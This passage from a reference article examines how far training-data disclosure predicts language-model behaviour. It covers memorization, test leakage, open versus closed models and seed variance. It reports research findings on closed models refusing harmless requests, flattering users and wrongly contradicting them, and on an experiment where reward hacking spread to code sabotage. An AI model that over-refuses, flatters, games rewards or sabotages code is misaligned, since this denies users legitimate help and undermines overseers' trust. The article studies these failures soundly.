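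Neither the summary nor counts from the Pile would show whether SmolLM3 will correctly answer that Dante died in Ravenna or wrongly answer "Florence". The summary lists several very large collections of web pages and includes English and Italian among the model's six main languages, so the training data almost certainly mentions Dante many times. Counts from the Pile would support the same conclusion. To predict the model's answer, a researcher would need to read the passages about his death in the training corpus, and even then the prediction would be uncertain.

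The GNU General Public License is the best-known copyleft licence, a type that requires modified versions of a program to stay under the same terms. According to Hugging Face, the Stack v2, the corpus's main source of code, excludes software under copyleft licences. Ordinary web pages also reproduce the licence's text, and the summary has no figure for them, so a reader can't infer from the exclusion that the text is rare in the corpus or that the model won't be able to recite it. Someone with the corpus could count the copies, including versions with small changes.

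This prediction also depends on the training method, and the summary of Apertus 1.5 is more informative about that. The Swiss National AI Institute discloses that it used Goldfish loss, which leaves one token in 50, on average, out of the loss calculation, and claims that this "disables verbatim memorization" of sequences longer than 50 tokens. That claim is too strong. A 200-token passage has about four omitted tokens, and if the model guesses each one correctly half the time, it has a 6% chance of reproducing the whole passage. For a formulaic text such as a licence, it might guess correctly nine times in ten, which raises the chance to about 66%.

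SmolLM3's summary doesn't mention test questions, but it links to DCLM-baseline, a corpus in which Xu and colleagues found nearly complete copies of 32.6% of the questions in the ARC-Challenge test set. A reader who starts from the summary can therefore find a strong reason to doubt the model's ARC score without searching the data, but only because the dataset is public and somebody had already examined it. The reader would still need to know how much of DCLM-baseline the developers used, which isn't in the summary. Hugging Face promises the exact data mixtures in *SmolLM3*, its announcement of the model. Measuring the effect on the score would require retraining the model without the questions.

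**Claiming to be another company's model.** Hugging Face discloses that it generated part of SmolLM3's post-training data with two Qwen3 models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba. If some of those answers include the words "I am Qwen", SmolLM3 might also introduce itself as Qwen. The summary is enough to raise this suspicion, and a search of the post-training data would quickly show whether such answers exist. Tülu 3's 220 identity prompts suggest that even a few hundred such answers could matter. The summary is much less helpful for general traits such as toxicity. It describes filters that favour educational pages, but the experiments with 4chan text showed that a cleaner corpus doesn't always lead to a less toxic model after post-training.

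SmolLM3 is an unusually favourable case because all its sources are public. If a company that used its own crawl and licensed books filled in the same template, readers would have few links to follow. The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline", and providers differ in how well they meet it. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found and graded 80 summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that some contain vague and incomplete answers. Its *Apertus v1.5* gives Apertus 1.5 a C and a C+, and notes that the developers declared the use of crawlers without giving any details.

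Blankvoort and colleagues developed the grading method to assess how clear and complete a summary is and whether people can use it to exercise their rights. A high grade therefore doesn't mean that a summary is good for forecasting. For example, they gave SmolLM3's section on public datasets 96% for transparency, although it doesn't show how much of the training text came from each dataset.

### The least access each prediction needs

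The last column of this table is this reference's own judgement, based on the experiments described above. No study has directly compared all these levels of access. "Similar corpus" means the developer would not have to disclose any text, as long as outsiders know roughly what kind of data the model was trained on and how recent it is.

| Prediction | Property of the data | Lowest sufficient level |
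|---|---|---|
| Which main languages the model handles best | share of text in each language | summary with measured shares |
| Whether it has some ability in an unlisted language | stray text in that language | random sample |
| Average accuracy on common facts | relevant document counts | similar corpus |
| Which sums a partly skilled model gets right | frequency of the numbers | similar corpus |
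| The answer to one obscure question | what the relevant documents claim | full access, with much uncertainty left |
| How likely the model is to repeat a known passage | number of copies, and the training objective | query access, plus a sentence about the objective |
| Which unknown passages it may repeat | all repeated text | full access |
| Whether a test set has leaked | test questions found with their answers | query access that shows some surrounding text |
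| How much the leak raised the score | change in the score when the questions are absent | full access and retraining |
| Which of two corpora gives better exam scores | scores of small models trained on each | large random sample of both |
| How toxic a base model is compared with another | share of toxic text | random sample |
| How an assistant behaves after post-training on a given corpus | content and order of all training stages | none shown to be enough without running models |
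| Broad changes caused by preference pairs | differences between preferred and rejected answers | large sample of the pairs, plus the model before training on them |
| A habit caused by a few hundred examples | accidental links between prompts and answers | full access to the post-training data |

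## Do findings from open-data models hold for closed frontier models?

The broad findings probably hold for closed models too. A closed model is likely to know common facts better than rare ones, and to repeat passages that occur many times in its corpus. Findings about a particular habit, or an exact percentage, are much less likely to hold. Outsiders can't test either kind of finding directly on closed models, because they don't have the training data.

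### How large is the gap?

The strongest fully open-data model in late 2026 appears to be K2-Horizon, which the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi released in September. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters to process each token. According to its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), IFM pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained it on about 1.9 trillion more.

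One shared measure is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the index with 53 points each. Qwen3.8, an open-weight model with 2.4 trillion parameters, scored 40. K2-Horizon has 31 points in Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, which doesn't give the version of the index but lists tests that match those in the September version. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models or the number of training tokens, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is due to scale.

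Eric Xing, IFM's founder, told Reuters that the release should show that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive", as reported in CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. That is fair for some tasks. The model's download page, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, compares it with several closed models, though not with GPT-6 Astra. These are some of the scores, in percent:

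| Test | K2-Horizon | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon (using software tools) | 65.3 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working in a command line) | 70.2 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 23 | 45 | 40 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination rate | 74.7 | 10 | 61 |

The last two rows cover factual recall. The non-hallucination rate is how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it fails to give the correct one, usually by saying that it doesn't know. These figures imply that K2-Horizon gives a wrong answer to about 19% of all the questions, Sonnet 5 to 23% and GPT-5.6 Terra to 50%. Terra answers nearly twice as many questions correctly as K2-Horizon but also gives far more wrong answers. Counts of relevant training documents might help predict which facts a model can recall, but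 they can't predict whether it will guess when it can't recall one. IFM trained K2-Horizon specifically to abstain, so the difference in guessing probably comes from post-training.

Most research on data and behaviour used much weaker models than K2-Horizon. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. By this estimate, pretraining K2-Horizon took about 100 times as much computing as pretraining the largest Pythia model.

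### Patterns that recur

The best reason to expect these findings to hold for closed models is that several have already recurred in quite different models. Accuracy on trivia rises with the number of relevant documents in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and Kandpal and colleagues, using a proxy corpus, found that it seemed to do so in GPT-3 as well. Memorization rises with the number of copies in GPT-J and in the *Hubble* models, which have different corpora and developers. Michaelov and colleagues found the same stages of learning in three network designs. It would be surprising if none of these patterns held in closed language models, since they also learn by predicting tokens.

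K2-Horizon adds evidence about size and design. IFM pretrained four of its smaller models, with between 3.7 and 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens. After adjustment for size, their losses fell along nearly identical curves. One of the four is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a seventh as many parameters per token as the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. After mid-training, the two scored within 2.4 percentage points of each other on all ten measures that IFM reports. This suggests that not knowing a closed model's design may matter less than not knowing its data, but the comparison covers only one pair, and models with similar average scores can answer individual questions differently.

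Even a pattern that recurs at every model size can be hard to extrapolate. IFM compared three mixtures of training data, and the one that worked best for 1.5-billion-parameter models was predicted to be the worst at 32 billion. Mathematics and instruction data helped the small models quickly, but their benefit levelled off, while web text became more useful as models grew.

The reversal is a forecast that IFM made by fitting trends to small models and extending them to 32 billion parameters. The predicted difference between the best and worst mixtures was only about two points. Still, the example shows why a trend across several sizes is better evidence about a frontier model than a result at one size, even if the trend must be extended far beyond the sizes tested.

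### Similar failures in closed models

SURF, the search tool that Murray and colleagues used to find misplaced behaviours in Tülu 3, only needs to be able to send prompts to a model, so the team also ran it on six closed models from late 2025. For each model and behaviour, the search ended with 75 prompts. The table gives the percentage of these prompts on which the model failed.

| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
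|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Ignoring a user's distress or other needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Unnecessary mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

Some of the failures closely resemble Tülu 3's. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request containing words such as "invoice" and "voucher". Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

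These percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, and a score of 0 doesn't show that a model never fails. GPT-5.1 scored 0 for unnecessary code, but Murray and colleagues give an example in which it answered a list of sentences like "If it's sunny, go for a walk" with a Python program.

The search was also more likely to find Tülu 3's failures than other models', because it built its prompts from a list of attributes that the team had extracted from Tülu 3's training prompts. If a closed developer's data links some behaviour to a feature missing from that list, SURF could easily miss that behaviour. This may partly explain why Tülu 3 has the highest rate for three of the five behaviours.

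The results are good evidence that closed models have the same kinds of failure, but much weaker evidence that the failures have the same kind of cause. For Tülu 3, the team found the likely training examples, changed some of them and trained new models. For the closed models, they could only infer a cause from the similarity, because they could not see which feature of a prompt set off the behaviour or where the model had learned it. Haiku's reply about 13 could come from too many examples of correcting mistaken users, as in Tülu 3, or from a reward for catching errors. Generalising is also risky because results differed among the three Claude models. The search made Haiku and Sonnet refuse harmless requests every time, but almost never made Opus do so.

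### Behaviour learned from rewards

In one common method of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times and learns from its own attempts. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the average reward of all G attempts:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so the two successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If both successful attempts happened to begin by restating the problem in French, the model will become slightly more likely to do that. Someone who read the published tasks would find no source for the habit, because neither the problem nor the scoring program contains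 any French.

If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. In *Olmo 3*, the model kept generating until each batch was full of attempts it could learn from. Which problems affected the model therefore depended on what it could already do at that point in training, and the published list may include problems that had no effect.

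Olmo 3's RL-Zero models preserve more of this process than most releases. The developers published four datasets, for mathematics, code, instruction following and a mixture of all three, with a series of checkpoints for each. All four series start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, so researchers can compare them to find out which kind of task produced a behaviour and roughly when it appeared. They can also rerun the tasks on a checkpoint to see the sort of answers the model was learning from. This won't recover the original attempts, because generation involves chance and the model keeps changing between checkpoints. Developers could largely solve this by saving every attempt and its reward.

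The record is harder to interpret for a model that acts in an environment. IFM trained separate versions of K2-Horizon in five areas, including web search and tool use, and then merged their parameters into one model. During training, these versions attempted tasks that involved search engine results and replies from a simulated user, which a list of the tasks doesn't contain. To trace a behaviour of the finished model, a researcher would have to find out which of the five versions it came from, or whether it appeared only after the merger.

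Reinforcement learning can also produce harmful behaviour that would be hard to predict from the tasks. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and others gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users, although neither behaviour was rewarded. A search of the documents might have found the descriptions of cheating, but to predict the result, a researcher would also have needed to know that the scoring program had loopholes.

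Example answers still matter, since all the habits that Murray and colleagues tracked in Tülu 3 persisted through reinforcement learning. Closed developers don't disclose how much reinforcement learning they do, so it is unclear whether habits learned from example answers persist as well in their models.

### Text written by other models

About 10 trillion of the tokens IFM used to pretrain K2-Horizon's models are synthetic, meaning that software, mostly language models, generated them. If all of these tokens are in the 22-trillion-token corpus, they make up about 45% of it. The synthetic text includes worked solutions to 250 million mathematics problems and reasoning about 259 million programming tasks.

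IFM did not check most of this material. It argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that the few wrong ones are ordinary noise. This is reasonable if the errors are random, because the correct version will be more common than any single mistake. But a language model often repeats the same mistake. If the model that wrote the solutions always got one kind of problem wrong in the same way, K2-Horizon would have learned the mistake from thousands of examples.

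Anyone with the corpus can search and count the synthetic text in it. Behaviour needn't be harder to predict from synthetic text than from web pages, but it is harder to explain. Olmo 3's developers created preference pairs for its reasoning models by taking the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. They believe that the model learns mainly from the difference between the two. If Olmo 3 picks up a habit from these answers, a researcher can trace it to Qwen3 but no further, because Alibaba has not released Qwen3's training data. The rest of the post-training data for Olmo 3's assistants also draws on other models, some of them closed.

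K2-Horizon has a more basic limitation, because the 21.6 terabytes of training data that *K2-Horizon* lists are all for pretraining. For mid-training and post-training, it provides the programs that generated the data rather than the data itself. Running them again would probably produce similar text on the same subjects, but not the same sentences. This may be enough to study broad effects, but it would not reliably reproduce an accidental pattern in a few hundred examples, like the one in Tülu 3's identity prompts. The flagship's last round of fine-tuning alone used 330 billion tokens, more than Pythia's entire training run, so its data could contain many such patterns.

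### How much varies when the data stays the same

Even models trained on exactly the same corpus can differ, because each training run begins with a seed, a number that sets the random starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data. In *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and others repeated Pythia's training with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the five original models, there were 50 runs.

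The team found that scores on standard tests, the linguistic information inside the models and the stages of training were highly consistent across seeds and sizes, apart from some outlier runs. This supports forecasts about averages, such as how well a model of a given size will do on a test. It is weaker evidence about particular answers or rare bad behaviour, since two models can have the same score but fail on different questions. The largest of these models is also tiny by current standards.

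The variation between seeds limits how accurate a forecast from the data can be. Suppose two models train on the same documents with different seeds, and a forecaster who knows only the documents predicts which questions each will answer correctly. The forecaster has to make the same prediction for both. Wherever one model is right and the other wrong, the prediction fails for one of them. If this happens on a share d of the questions, the average accuracy of the forecasts can't exceed

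1 − d/2.

If d = 0.2, even a perfect understanding of the corpus would give at most 90%. Researchers could measure d for any open-data model they can afford to train twice, but outsiders can't measure it for a closed model.

Scores can also change sharply within a single run. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell by about 28 points between two checkpoints early in mid-training and recovered by the next one. The loss did not jump at the same time. A researcher who had tested only the low-scoring checkpoint might have wrongly blamed the latest training data for the drop.

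### Why developers keep their data private

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of the fall reflects a change in the kinds of models people download, because many of the popular models in 2022 were small models for classifying or comparing text, not chat assistants.

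Developers have strong legal, privacy and competitive reasons not to publish their training data. A company that releases a corpus containing copyrighted books distributes copies of them and gives the owners evidence for a lawsuit. Books3 was removed from the Pile after a complaint, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Web corpora also contain millions of email addresses and phone numbers, which are much easier to collect from a published file than from scattered pages. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons for withholding how it had built its dataset. Companies that publish weights also withhold some models, and the Olmo 3 team suspects that Alibaba did not release the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for competitive reasons.

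Researchers can study only the kinds of data that someone was willing and able to publish. K2-Horizon's natural text comes from web crawls, Wikipedia, scientific papers, patents, court opinions, old books and similar public sources. A closed company may also have licensed recent books and news archives, or paid specialists to write examples. If so, a forecast based on public corpora would probably underestimate how much of a recent novel the company's model can repeat.

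Cost also limits what researchers can study. The newest fully open models from the Allen Institute (Ai2) have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Ai2, 2026) presents them as a way to study how models learn with a modest computing budget. Researchers can more easily afford to repeat an experiment with changed data on small models, but these models are even further from frontier models than K2-Horizon is.

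User feedback may be the most important data missing from open releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Neither the Allen Institute nor IFM runs a chat service on that scale, so researchers can't use their releases to study what a model learns from millions of such ratings.
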